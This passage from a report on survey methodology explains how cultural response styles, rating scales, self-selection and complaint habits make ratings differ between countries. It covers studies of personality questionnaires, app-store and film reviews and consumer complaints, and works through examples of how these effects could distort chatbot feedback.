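| Japan | 0.59 | 1 | 4 |
| Benin | 0.68 | 22 | 22 |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 12 | 5 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.71 | 21 | 15 |
| Changchun | 0.72 | 18 | 11 |

The correction weakened the correlation between conscientiousness and national income per person from −.71 to −.33, which is not distinguishable from zero with 22 samples. It made almost no difference to individuals, whose scores before and after it correlated at .98, so a correction that hardly affects comparisons between students can still greatly change comparisons between countries.

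The corrected ranking may be wrong, because the correction also removes any real differences in conscientiousness that vary with extreme responding. Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that living among conscientious people might cause students to give extreme ratings, or that some unknown factor might cause both. They find these explanations less plausible because conscientiousness includes caution, which should discourage extreme judgments about people described in only a few lines. They also doubt that a personality trait could account for half of the differences in national income, as the uncorrected correlation would imply. But they had no measure of conscientiousness that didn't rely on ratings, and ratings by friends would not help, since friends from the same country probably share a response style.

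In an earlier analysis of the same data, Mõttus and colleagues tested whether people in different countries apply different standards when they judge conscientiousness. If they do, students in a country with high standards should have rated both themselves and the imagined people lower. The researchers found little sign of this, so extreme responding is the better-supported explanation for the puzzling ranking.

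### Changing the language or the scale

Researchers can also ask the same questions in different languages or on different response scales. In a 2009 study, Harzing and colleagues compared five-point and seven-point scales, and gave half of their students an English questionnaire and the other half a version in their own language. They assigned the versions at random, usually within the same class, so that English proficiency would not determine which students answered in English.

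Students' answers differed more between countries when they answered in their native languages than when they answered in English. The researchers measured this with the F statistic, which compares variation between countries with variation within them. On questions about what makes an ideal job, F was 46% lower in English than in the native languages on the five-point scale, and 32% lower on the seven-point scale. An English questionnaire can therefore make countries look more alike.

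Each student answered in only one language, so the experiment compares answers from different but similar people. Harzing and colleagues cite studies that explain language effects by cultural accommodation, including an earlier one of Chinese bilinguals in Hong Kong. Asking each bilingual to answer in both languages would remove differences between people, but respondents might remember their first answers and try to be consistent. Harzing and colleagues raise the same concern about asking people to both rate and rank the same options.

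The comparison of scales used only the native-language questionnaires. With seven points instead of five, middle answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% of the total, and answers at the ends fell from 28.2% to 23.2%. Some of the drop in middle answers comes from the added points alone, because a person choosing at random would pick the middle 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 14.3% on a seven-point scale. Differences between countries, again measured by F, fell by 69% for middle responding, 43% for extreme responding, 34% for disagreement and 28% for agreement.

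The five-point answers came from undergraduates between 2001 and 2003, and the seven-point answers from MBA students with an average age of 32 in 2005 and 2006. The second questionnaire also had more questions. Some of the change could come from the people or the questions rather than the scale. However, two earlier studies that Harzing and colleagues cite also found less extreme responding on longer scales. In one, extreme responding among Hispanic respondents disappeared on a ten-point scale. In the other, it declined as the number of points increased in the United States, Mexico, Australia and France.

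The labels at the ends of a scale, known as scale anchors, also affect ratings. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* summarizes an experiment that Harzing and three colleagues published in 2012. They asked Chinese people in China and Australia, Anglo-Australians, and two groups of German students to rate, on a ten-point scale, whether various workplace attitudes and behaviors were more typically Australian or more typically Chinese. Participants then rated the performance of an employee who behaved that way, from low to high.

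Participants chose the ends of the scale more often when the labels were opposites, Australian and Chinese, than when the labels marked levels of one quality, performance. Those who had learned about cross-national differences gave more extreme answers to the Australian or Chinese question, probably because they were more confident, but not to the performance question. Extreme responding can therefore vary within the same person, depending on the labels and on how much the person knows about the subject. A scale that rates chatbot answers from "poor" to "excellent" is more like the performance scale.

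### Ranking instead of rating

Harzing and colleagues also tested ranking as an alternative to rating scales. They gave the MBA students short scenarios about problems at work and asked them to rank the best three responses from a list for each one. In one scenario, a manager's superior makes a technical mistake in front of potential clients. The options include correcting him politely in the meeting, talking to him afterwards, and doing nothing because any action would make him lose face.

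Ranking removes response styles because students cannot agree with everything, choose only the middle or give top marks throughout. The researchers gave 3 points to the option a student ranked first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the rest, so every student's points added up to 6 per scenario.

To check whether the rankings measured something meaningful, Harzing and colleagues compared the results with country clusters from GLOBE, a large cross-cultural study of leadership. With rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada, as GLOBE would suggest, while with ratings it was closest to Malaysia. This supports ranking, although the rankings concerned management and the ratings concerned ideal jobs, so the topic may explain some of the difference. GLOBE is also an imperfect standard, since Harzing and colleagues note that some of its questions used agree–disagree scales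 and show signs of acquiescence.

Ranking also reduced the effect of language but did not remove it. The difference between countries was significantly smaller in English than in the native languages for only 25% of the response options, compared with 69% of the questions on the seven-point scale. The average reduction was about the same for both (31% and 32%). Scenarios supply context, which may make a foreign language easier to follow, and they don't depend on exact translations of labels such as "very good".

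However, a ranking contains no information about overall quality. A student who thinks all seven options are terrible gives out the same 6 points as one who thinks they are all excellent. Ranking also requires several options, so Harzing and colleagues consider it unsuitable for staff appraisals, in which a manager judges one person's performance. Pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers have the same strengths and weaknesses, since they are rankings of two items.

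### Centering and dividing by the spread

Once people have given ratings, researchers can only adjust them. The simplest adjustment is centering, the first step of standardizing, which subtracts each person's average from their ratings. Centering assumes that people's averages differ only because of their rating habits.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben live in different countries and each rate four answers from a chatbot. The chatbot writes better in Ana's language than in Ben's, and Ana also tends to rate everything one point higher than she thinks it deserves.

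| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's opinion | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ana's rating | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ana's rating, centered | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Ben's opinion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben's rating | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben's rating, centered | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Their average ratings differ by two points. One point comes from Ana's habit and the other from the better answers she received. Centering removes both, so the company would conclude that the chatbot works equally well in the two languages.

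A fixed item could separate the two causes. Suppose Ana and Ben also rate the same letter, which both privately think deserves a 3. Ana gives it a 4 and Ben gives it a 3, so the company can subtract one point from all of Ana's ratings and keep the remaining one-point difference. King and colleagues described the two assumptions behind this correction. Ana must be as generous with the letter as with her own answers, and she and Ben must see the same quality in it. The second assumption is harder to defend if they read the letter in different languages.

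After centering, the analyst can correct for extreme and middle responding by dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the person's average. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1, so both sets become −1, 0 and +1. This is right if the two people had the same opinions but one avoids the ends of the scale. If one person received a terrible answer and an excellent one while the other received three ordinary ones, the adjustment hides a real difference. It also cannot be used for anyone who gives every answer the same rating, because their standard deviation is zero.

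Harzing and colleagues note that standardizing suits only questionnaires that cover many subjects. In a questionnaire about a single subject, a person's average rating mostly reflects their opinion of that subject, so subtracting the average removes what the researcher wanted to know. Chatbot ratings are closer to this case, since they all concern the quality of one product.

### Models with a term for extreme responding

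Item-response models estimate how likely a person is to choose each option, given the question's properties and how much of a trait the person has. To correct for response style, researchers add each person's tendency to choose extreme options to the model and estimate it together with the trait. If a student strongly agrees with some statements and strongly disagrees with others, the model attributes part of that pattern to the student's style.

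*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compares two widely used models for making this correction. It applies both to statements with four response options, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree").

The multidimensional nominal response model calculates a weight for each option and divides it by the sum of all four weights to get a probability. In simplified form:

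weight of option *k* = exp(*a* × trait × *s* + *b* × extreme style × *e* + *c*)

Here *s* is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four options, so a stronger trait favors higher options. The value of *e* is 1 for the two outer options and 0 for the two inner ones, so a stronger extreme style favors the outer options. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the statement, and *c* also differs by option.

The item response tree model splits the answer into two decisions. The person first decides whether to agree or disagree, which depends only on the trait, and then whether to do so moderately or strongly, which depends on both the trait and the extreme response style.

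Extreme style can therefore change which side of the scale a person chooses in the nominal model, but not in the tree model. In the nominal model, making the outer options more attractive raises the probability of the one the person already leans toward more than that of the opposite one. With values from the simulations by Schoenmakers and colleagues (*a* and *b* both 1.5, and a statement whose options are balanced around the average person), someone one unit above average on the trait has a 90% chance of agreeing if her extreme style is average. The chance rises to 95% if her extreme style is one unit higher and falls to 84% if it is one unit lower.

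Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated answers from two groups with the same average trait and, in some conditions, different average extreme styles, then checked whether each model could recover the true values. In one condition, the nominal model generated the answers, the questionnaire had ten statements that were fairly hard to agree with, and the second group's average extreme style was one unit higher. An analysis with no correction put that group's average trait 0.51 too low, which is a large error because the trait has a standard deviation of 1. The tree model put it 0.19 too low, and the nominal model removed the error.

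When the tree model had generated the answers instead, the estimate was 0.34 too low without correction and 0.18 too high with the nominal model. In both cases, correcting with the wrong model left a smaller error than not correcting, but the correction was too small in the first case and too large in the second. When the statements were balanced around the average person, all the methods estimated the averages accurately, but not the spread of the trait.

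The same disagreement can arise with real answers. Schoenmakers and colleagues compared how 2,863 students in Costa Rica and 3,389 in Malaysia responded to nine statements about working hard at mathematics, such as paying attention in class. The data came from the 2012 round of PISA, an international study of school students.

| Analysis | Malaysia's average relative to Costa Rica's | 95% confidence interval |
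|---|---|---|
| No correction for extreme style | −0.36 | −0.417 to −0.307 |
| Tree model | −0.15 | −0.214 to −0.077 |
| Nominal model | −0.03 | −0.107 to 0.057 |

Compared with the Costa Ricans, the Malaysian students have a clearly weaker work ethic, a slightly weaker one, or one that is not significantly different, depending on the analysis. Both models that correct for extreme style fit the data far better than the analysis without a correction, and the tree model fit slightly better than the nominal model. Schoenmakers and colleagues chose these two countries because the models gave different results for them, and they do not claim that this happens often. They recommend checking how well each model fits and deciding beforehand what extreme style means, since a researcher who thinks it affects only the strength of an answer should prefer the tree model.

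### From questionnaires to real services

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Mõttus and colleagues studied only university students, Harzing and colleagues only business students, and the PISA data come from schools. The surveys by King and colleagues and by Salomon and colleagues covered adults living in the community, so the vignette method can also be used outside classrooms. But the gap between students in two countries may differ in size from the gap between all chatbot users in those countries.

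The tasks also differed from rating a service, because participants judged imagined people, job preferences or management problems with nothing at stake. Someone who has just received a useless answer to an urgent question may rate it more harshly than she would rate an imagined employee, which would violate the assumption of response consistency. If annoyance affects ratings more in some countries than in others, a correction based on vignettes would miss that difference.

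The experiments also had high response rates. Harzing and colleagues report rates of 80% to 100%, which sweets or class credit helped achieve in some countries. Most chatbot users, by contrast, never rate an answer.

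## How app-store and online review ratings differ between countries

App-store customers choose what to download, whether to rate it and how much to write, whereas students in a classroom experiment rate whatever the researcher assigns. App-store reviews therefore resemble chatbot feedback more than questionnaires do, but they are harder to interpret because the reviewers select themselves.

Public ratings tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. For *User Feedback in the AppStore*, Pagano and Maalej collected 1,126,453 reviews of 1,100 popular apps from Apple's App Store in September 2012. Of these, 62% gave five stars, 12% one star and 4% two stars. About 90% of the reviewers had written a single review, so researchers can't standardize each person's ratings.

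### Reviews of the same apps in eight countries

Most tools that automatically sort app reviews for bug reports and feature requests were trained on American reviews in English. *User feedback in the app store* (Guzman, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 2,560 reviews of seven free apps, all in English and drawn from eight countries, and compared them with the countries' scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Reviews from more individualist countries were longer and contained less that a developer could use. Ratings and sentiment also varied with the cultural scores. However, the sample left out anyone who wrote in another language, and the eight countries' scores for uncertainty avoidance were too similar to study its effect.

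Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman (2021), in *Does Culture Matter?*, filled both gaps. They collected 647,141 reviews of 15 apps, five paid and ten free, that users had written in Chinese, English, French, German or Spanish over about six months in 2019 and 2020. They chose two countries for each combination of high and low individualism and uncertainty avoidance:

| | High uncertainty avoidance | Low uncertainty avoidance |
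|---|---|---|
| High individualism | France, Germany | United States, United Kingdom |
| Low individualism (collectivist) | Mexico, Pakistan | China, Singapore |

The number of reviews varied greatly between countries, so the researchers drew 390 from each, 3,120 in all. They tried to spread these evenly across the apps and matched each app's sample to its actual mix of star ratings. Without equal samples from each country, the countries with the most reviews would have dominated the results, as they would in pooled feedback.

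Two people read each review without seeing its star rating, scored its sentiment from very negative (−2) to very positive (+2), and sorted it into categories such as bug report and feature request. The researchers adjusted the character counts to compare review lengths across languages, since "I am going home" takes 12 letters in English, 17 in French and 6 characters in Chinese.

| Feature of the reviews | Individualist countries compared with collectivist ones | High uncertainty avoidance compared with low |
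|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Lower | No significant difference |
| Spread of ratings | No significant difference | Not tested |
| Spread of sentiment | Wider | Not tested |
| Length | Longer | Shorter |
| Share useful to developers | Lower, but only where uncertainty avoidance is low | No significant difference |

Fischer and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist countries rate more generously to preserve harmony, and write less because they expect readers to know the context. They attribute the shorter reviews from countries high in uncertainty avoidance to concern about privacy.

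The differences are small. Judging from the published test statistics, individualism accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in ratings, or roughly 0.18 stars between individualist and collectivist countries. It accounted for about 2% of the variance in review length, and uncertainty avoidance for about 1%. The gap in useful content between the two groups was about four percentage points. In the surveys and vignette experiments, differences between countries or cultural groups usually accounted for 8% or more of the variance in response style, but the figures are not strictly comparable because sorting countries into individualist and collectivist ignores the differences within each group.

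A difference of 0.18 stars could still matter to a company that sorts complaints by rating. Fischer and colleagues point out that some tools treat reviews with fewer stars as more urgent. If collectivist users give an extra star to an app that crashes, their crash reports will tend to rank lower. Tools that treat long reviews as more informative would similarly favor reviews from individualist countries.

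It is less clear that individualism causes the difference. The test treats the 3,120 reviews as independent, but they come from only four individualist and four collectivist countries. The individualist countries are all rich and Western, while Singapore is the only rich collectivist one. Other differences between the groups, such as income or education, could produce the same result, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge.

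A study of more countries found the opposite relationship. Kübler, Pauwels and colleagues (2018), in *App Popularity*, tracked 20 top-selling paid apps in 60 countries for 276 days in 2011 and 2012. Apps had higher average ratings in more individualist countries, with a correlation of .27. A country 25 points higher on the individualism scale had ratings about 0.18 stars higher, the same size as the gap Fischer and colleagues found in the opposite direction. Because the 60-country study covered only successful paid apps and its data are eight years older, both results may be right for their own apps, but neither supports a general rule that individualists are harsher raters.

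### Two markets with the same average

The individualist reviewers in the eight-country study varied more in how warmly or angrily they wrote, even though their star ratings were no more spread out. Average ratings can hide differences of this kind. In an invented example, 100 people in each of two countries rate the same app:

| Rating | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 30 | 2 |
| 2 stars | 5 | 13 |
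| 3 stars | 10 | 40 |
| 4 stars | 5 | 33 |
| 5 stars | 50 | 12 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Half of the users in country A love the app and nearly a third detest it, while almost everyone in country B finds it fairly good or fairly poor. A company that looks only at averages would conclude that the app does equally well in both countries.

A company that counts positive ratings would see a difference between the countries, but which one came out ahead would depend on the cutoff. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as positive, country A leads 55% to 45%. If a 3 also counts, country B leads 85% to 65%. A team that reads only the one-star reviews will hear from 30 people in A and two in B.

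The same improvement can also affect average ratings differently. Suppose an update pleases ten people in each country. In A, it turns ten one-star ratings into fives, which raises the average by 0.4. In B, it turns ten threes into fours, which raises the average by 0.1. If the company judges updates by the change in the average, pleasing the same number of users counts four times as much in A.

The two distributions can arise in several ways. The users in A may really disagree more, perhaps because the app works on some phones and crashes on others. They may have an extreme response style. Or they may have the same range of opinions as the users in B, but those with moderate opinions don't rate.

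### American and Chinese film ratings

Koh, Hu and Clemons (2010), in *Do online reviews reflect a product's true perceived quality?*, compared ratings by American users of IMDb, a film website, with ratings by users of Douban, a Chinese site modeled on it. They drew 1,000 random films from each site and kept those with an average rating in the middle of the scale, 5 out of 10 on IMDb and 3 out of 5 on Douban. Ratings of the 92 such films on IMDb formed a U-shaped distribution, with most at the two ends of the scale, while ratings of the 151 on Douban formed a bell-shaped one, with most in the middle.

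Since the two sets contained different films, Koh and colleagues then looked up IMDb's 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked films on Douban. Chinese users gave the highest-ranked films fewer top marks than American users did, but a higher average rating. The difference was larger for the lowest-ranked films. Most Americans gave them one star, while the Chinese ratings again formed a bell curve.

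Scale length is unlikely to explain the result. In the survey experiments, people chose the ends less often when a scale had more points, so IMDb's ten-point scale should have produced fewer extreme ratings than Douban's five-point one.

The choice of films is a greater problem. The researchers picked them from the top and bottom of IMDb's ranking, so their IMDb ratings were bound to be extreme. Films chosen by their Douban rank might have looked less extreme on IMDb. The top films also had about six times as many ratings on IMDb as on Douban, and the bottom films had 46 times as many (191,411 against 4,151). Perhaps few people in China had seen the bottom films, which would explain the shortage of Chinese ratings more simply than Koh and colleagues' view that collectivists avoid writing bad reviews.

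To test whether people who post ratings are typical film viewers, the researchers compared each site's ratings with those of people who had another reason to rate. For Americans they used MovieLens, which recommends films based on a user's own ratings. Its users rate as many films as they can to improve their recommendations. The distribution of about a million MovieLens ratings had a single peak instead of a U shape. For China, the researchers asked students to rate 16 films, and 87 replied. Their ratings resembled those on Douban, and the averages did not differ significantly.

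Koh and colleagues conclude that Americans with moderate opinions tend not to post on IMDb, so its ratings represent American viewers less well than Douban's represent Chinese viewers. On this reading, the U-shaped distribution of IMDb ratings comes from who chooses to rate, not from an American habit of using the ends of the scale, which would also appear in the MovieLens ratings. Standardizing the IMDb scores to correct for extreme response style would therefore treat the wrong cause, and moderate viewers would still be missing.

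The evidence for this is indirect. The MovieLens ratings cover 3,900 films of all kinds, not just the 200 at the extremes of IMDb's ranking, and a comparison based on 87 students could easily miss a real difference. Koh and colleagues also surveyed 212 students in Singapore, whose ratings resembled Douban's. Two-thirds said they would rate a film online if they liked it very much, but only 29% would do so if it greatly disappointed them. Reluctance to complain could therefore make ratings in some countries more favorable than people's actual opinions.

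### Conformity and emotion

Most sites show reviewers the earlier ratings, and reviewers may follow them. Hong and colleagues (2016), cited by Fischer and colleagues, found that reviewers from individualist countries departed further from earlier reviews and expressed more emotion. If so, ratings from a country where reviewers conform would cluster around the first few, and they would contain less independent information than the same number of ratings from a country where reviewers ignore earlier ratings.

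Koh and colleagues tested for conformity by estimating how each new rating depended on the average of the ratings already posted for that film. Among the worst films, a one-point drop in the average went with a drop of 0.93 in the next rating on Douban and 1.19 on IMDb. They infer that Chinese reviewers stay within the consensus while Americans go beyond it.

This is weak evidence. The difference between the two sites is significant only at the 10% level in the published results. More importantly, the average would predict the next rating even if reviewers couldn't see it, because both depend on how good the film is. For the best films, the figure for Douban was only 0.24, but it would be near 1 if people followed the consensus. A better test would have some reviewers rate a film after seeing its average and others rate the same film without seeing it.

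### One hotel, guests from 77 countries

*Does Culture Matter?* and the film study compare products that people use in their own countries, whereas *Hotel's online reviews and ratings* (2019) covers 1,821 comments about a single hotel, the Catalonia Sagrada Familia, by guests from 77 countries. Guests from countries that scored low on power distance and uncertainty avoidance wrote detailed reviews more often, as did guests from collectivist countries.

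The hotel result for uncertainty avoidance agrees with Fischer and colleagues, who found shorter app reviews in countries where it was high. The result for individualism contradicts their finding that reviews from individualist countries were longer. The contradiction may come from the hotel sample, which averages only 24 comments per country and draws on people who can afford a trip abroad, who are not typical of their country. It may also be real, because app reviews and hotel reviews serve different purposes, and a cultural score that predicts the length of one need not predict the length of the other.

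Guests at the same hotel do not all have the same experience. A low rating from guests who can't talk to the receptionist in their own language may reflect worse service.

The usefulness of a review also depends on who reads it. *The role of cultural values in consumers' evaluation of online review helpfulness* examines 570,669 Booking.com reviews of 851 hotels by guests from 81 countries. Guests from more individualist countries were more likely to write reviews that other travelers found helpful. Yet the app studies found that reviews from individualist countries contained less useful information for developers, at least where uncertainty avoidance was low. Travelers and developers need different information, so a company that weights feedback by usefulness will favor different countries depending on which group it has in mind.

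### How readers respond to stars

The effect of ratings on what other people buy also differs between countries. When a fault appeared in the popular game Cut the Rope, its ratings fell around the world within hours. According to Kübler and colleagues, the game's popularity then dropped by 35% to 50% in countries such as China, Italy and Hungary, but by less than 15% in Denmark, Brazil and Vietnam.

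The researchers estimated how an app's sales rank in each country responded to its price, average star rating and number of ratings on the previous day. Their model controlled for updates, free versions of the same app and lasting differences in quality between apps. On average, a 1% higher star rating was associated with a sales rank about 0.03% better. The figure was 0.08% in Japan and 0.06% in the United States and Italy, but about 0.01% in Brazil.

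These percentages are small, but an app can lose half its stars in a short time. Kübler and colleagues calculated how far a developer would have to cut the price of a $1 app to regain its former rank after its average rating fell from four stars to two. In Germany, a cut to 75 cents would be enough. In the United States, the price would have to fall to 25 cents, and in China even 10 cents would not restore the rank, because Chinese buyers responded little to price.

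The researchers then looked for national characteristics that could explain the differences. Average ratings mattered more in individualist countries and, less clearly, in countries high in uncertainty avoidance. The number of ratings mattered more where power distance and uncertainty avoidance were high and incomes were more equal. The estimates also suggest that the number of ratings mattered more in richer countries, although the paper's summary table shows the opposite.

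Kübler and colleagues had thought that individualism could either increase or decrease the influence of reviews. People in collectivist cultures give more weight to others' opinions, but mostly those of people they know. Online reviews come from strangers, and readers can pick out the details that matter to them without following anyone's advice.

By contrast, *Does national culture explain consumers' reliance on online review* (2019) links greater reliance on ratings to collectivism, and lists Germany and China among the countries that rely on reviews least. In the app data, however, the average rating had a larger effect in both countries than it did on average across all 60 countries. The 2019 study also found that no single cultural value had a significant effect. Uncertainty avoidance is the only dimension that both studies link to greater reliance on ratings.

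How people respond to an app's ratings can change the ratings that follow. If a low average deters people who already had doubts about the app, those who still download it are likely to be fans, and their ratings will be higher. This would happen more in countries where buyers pay close attention to stars, so two countries with identical rating habits could end up with different averages.

### What else varies between markets

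Before anyone can treat a difference in stars as a difference in rating habits, several features of the market need ruling out.

An app with the same name may be a different product in each country. The eight-country study's 15 apps included Google Maps and Netflix, whose map quality and film selection vary by country. Ratings can also depend on when they are collected. Pagano and Maalej found that users posted most of their reviews within a few days of a new release, and that Apple cleared an app's reviews with each release. A sample from one week may therefore capture anger at a bug that a sample from the next month might miss. Kübler and colleagues found that updates of their 20 apps reached every country at once, so differences in release dates probably don't explain their results.

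Most developers charge the same price worldwide, but annual income per person in the 60 countries ranged from about $1,200 to $122,000. A $2 app could therefore cost a hundred times as much relative to income in one country as in another. People who pay more may expect more of an app. Pagano and Maalej found that users wrote longer reviews of apps that cost more than $6.99 than of cheaper ones, so a difference in review length between countries could reflect which apps people there buy.

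Many apps prompt users for a rating, and a developer who tests a prompt in one country first would create a difference in ratings between countries. Suppose 800 of an app's 1,000 users in a country are satisfied and 200 are not. Without a prompt, 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, which makes 8 good ratings and 10 bad ones. If the app prompts everyone and 10% of each group respond, it gets 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones. The share of good ratings rises from 44% to 80%, although nobody's opinion or rating habits have changed.

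People judge a product against the alternatives they know. A messaging app that seems excellent where its rivals are poor may seem ordinary where a local company makes a better one. Fischer and colleagues mention evidence that people in collectivist countries favor products from their own country, whether or not those products are better. Eight of the 15 apps they studied were American, so some apparent cultural differences in rating style may be preferences for local products.

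iPhones are expensive, so their owners in a poor country are probably richer than most people there. Kübler and colleagues reply that second-hand devices sold for up to 85% less than the original price, but they do not claim that app buyers represent any country's population. Urdu was not among the five languages in the eight-country study, so it included only Pakistani reviewers who wrote in another language, presumably English. In China, government filters block Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, three of the 15 apps, so reviewers there had probably gone to some trouble to use them.

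Users' willingness to rate apps also varies by country. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by Lim and colleagues (2015) in which users in Australia, Canada and Japan preferred not to rate apps, while Chinese users were more likely to rate them than users elsewhere.

Statistical controls can account for some of these factors if researchers have data on enough countries. The 60-country study could include income, inequality, age, education and smartphone ownership in its analysis of how buyers respond. Eight countries are too few to separate individualism from even two or three of these factors.

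A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer usually goes only to the company, so the user has no earlier ratings to follow and no public disagreement to avoid. That removes two of the reasons researchers give for generous ratings in collectivist countries. But each user rates a single answer to their own question, so the product being rated varies even more than an app does between countries.

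## Which dissatisfied customers speak up

A user who gets a useless answer from a chatbot can press thumbs-down, switch to another chatbot, grumble to a friend or carry on. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named two of these reactions exit and voice, terms that researchers still use. Exit means leaving, and voice means telling an organization what is wrong in the hope that it will improve. Luria, Levanon and colleagues (2015) note in *Status, National Culture and Customers' Propensity to Complain* that most dissatisfied customers do not complain, even when they think they would be justified.

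*Consumer Complaint Behavior* (Badghish, Stanton and Hu, 2018) distinguishes direct complaints to the seller or manufacturer, complaints to an outside body such as a regulator or a newspaper, private complaints to family or friends, and no complaint at all. Only direct complaints reach a company's feedback log. When a user leaves, the company's records show a drop in usage but not the reason.

Customers can combine these reactions. *Private and public voice* reports a survey of employees of businesses in five countries about a time they had switched service providers. Cultural orientation was related to whether they talked about it, whom they told and how likely they were to complain publicly. The categories of complaint may also differ between countries. *Taxonomy of Consumer Complaint Behavior* reports that answers from individualist countries fit a model with separate factors for complaining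 to the company, complaining privately and going to a third party, while Korean answers fit a model with only two, public and private.

### Equal satisfaction, unequal ratings

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers to each of two groups, and 80% of the answers in each group satisfy the user. Users in both groups rate 0.5% of the answers that satisfy them. The groups differ only in how often they rate the answers that don't.

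| | Outspoken group | Reserved group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying answers | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Thumbs-up (0.5% of these) | 400 | 400 |
| Unsatisfying answers | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of these that users rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 100 |
| Positive share of all ratings | 50% | 80% |

Equal satisfaction looks like a gap of 30 points. The general relationship is:

thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = (satisfying answers ÷ unsatisfying answers) × (rating rate when satisfied ÷ rating rate when dissatisfied)

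For the outspoken group this is 4 × ¼ = 1, or one thumbs-up for each thumbs-down. For the reserved group it is 4 × 1 = 4. Collecting more data doesn't close the gap, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of answers. The outspoken group would have to be satisfied with 94% of its answers to match the reserved group's 80% positive ratings.

Pooling the two groups gives 1,300 ratings, 62% of them positive. The outspoken group gave 400 of the 500 thumbs-downs, although both groups received the same number of bad answers. Engineers who read the complaints to decide what to fix would mostly fix that group's problems.

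The company can't calculate satisfaction from the log alone. For each group it knows two numbers, thumbs-up per answer and thumbs-down per answer, but there are three unknowns: the satisfaction rate and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. It could estimate the satisfaction rate by asking a random sample of users whether their last answer was good. If 80% of the outspoken group said yes, satisfied users would rate 0.4% ÷ 0.8 = 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.4% ÷ 0.2 = 2% of the time. This works only if nearly everyone in the sample replies, and if they mean the same thing by "good" as by a thumbs-up.

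The 30-point gap depends on a fourfold difference in how readily dissatisfied users rate. Studies of complaints give some idea of how large such differences are.

### Twelve European countries

In 2003, interviewers for the Eurobarometer, a survey that the European Commission runs regularly, asked people about occasions when they had to complain, or might have to, about a product or service. Did they complain to the salesperson, retailer or service provider, or would they? Luria and colleagues analyzed the answers of 8,479 people aged 15 and over in 12 countries and compared them with Hofstede's scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. These are some of the countries:

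| Country | Complained or would complain | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 72% | 31 | 29 |
| Ireland | 65% | 28 | 35 |
| Denmark | 64% | 18 | 23 |
| Germany | 51% | 35 | 65 |
| France | 51% | 68 | 86 |
| Greece | 39% | 60 | 112 |
| Belgium | 37% | 65 | 94 |

(The paper's text gives 64% as the highest figure, but its table has Sweden at 72%.)

People complained less in countries with high power distance or high uncertainty avoidance. In the researchers' model, the odds of complaining roughly halve as power distance rises from 11 (Austria) to 68 (France). But Greece, Belgium and France score high on both dimensions, so we can't tell from 12 countries which one matters. Differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, after allowing for gender, education, age and income.

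The odds of complaining also varied substantially within countries. They were about 40% lower among the elderly than among younger people. They were about 30% lower among people who had left school before 16, and among those in the poorest quarter of their country. Age and education mattered more in countries with low power distance, where people are less accepting of inequality. A log of complaints would therefore overrepresent young and well-schooled people, especially in those countries.

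Some people may have answered "yes" in interviews partly because of acquiescence, which Harzing found to be stronger in southern Europe than in the north. That would have raised the Greek, Spanish and Italian figures, yet all three were below those for Sweden, Denmark and Ireland. The real gap between north and south may therefore be wider than the measured one.

Swedes were about twice as likely as Belgians to say that they complain. If dissatisfied chatbot users differed by the same factor, and everything else were as in the reserved group above, ratings would be 80% positive in Belgium and 67% positive in Sweden. The gap would be 13 points instead of 30, but a company could still mistake it for a real difference in quality.

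### Face, harmony and hierarchy

Most explanations start from a contrast between individualist Western countries and collectivist Asian ones. *Recognizing cross-cultural differences in consumer complaint behavior and intentions* (2001), by Raymond Liu and Peter McClure, compared South Koreans with Americans and found differences in both complaint behavior and intentions. According to a summary by Badghish and colleagues, dissatisfied customers in the collectivist culture were less likely to complain openly and more likely to complain privately.

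Researchers have proposed several reasons why some dissatisfied customers don't complain. A complaint can make the customer or the employee lose face, meaning their standing in other people's eyes, and it disturbs harmony. Where people accept inequality, a customer who feels less powerful than the company may treat bad service as a fact of life. Complaining also has an uncertain outcome, which may put off people who dislike uncertainty.

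Individualists also tell friends about bad service, so the contrast with collectivists isn't clear-cut. *An examination of consumer advocacy and complaining behavior* (Chelminski and Coulter, 2011) found in an experiment that American adults were consistently more likely to tell other people about a service failure than to tell the company. The study used a convenience sample, so the size of the gap may not hold for Americans generally.

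Park and Mowen studied which personality traits go with a favorable attitude toward complaining in South Korea and the United States. In both countries, people who cared about value for money and believed in their own abilities were more favorable, and conscientious people were less favorable. The only trait whose effect differed was enjoyment of shopping, which went with a less favorable attitude among Americans and had no relation to it among Koreans. Mostly the same kinds of people seem to favor complaining in both countries, though Koreans could still complain less on average.

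The European figures also fit the contrast poorly. Sweden and Belgium are both rich Western countries, yet the gap between them is 35 points, larger than the one Badghish and colleagues found between Saudis and Filipinos.

### What customers expect to get back

People may also complain less where complaining doesn't work. Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues (2015), in *Customer Complaint Behavior*, point out that most cross-cultural studies compare Asian countries with the United States, which has the most generous return policies in the world. Even in France, Germany and Japan, shops are less accommodating than American ones. A study that ignores this may attribute the effect of return policies to culture.

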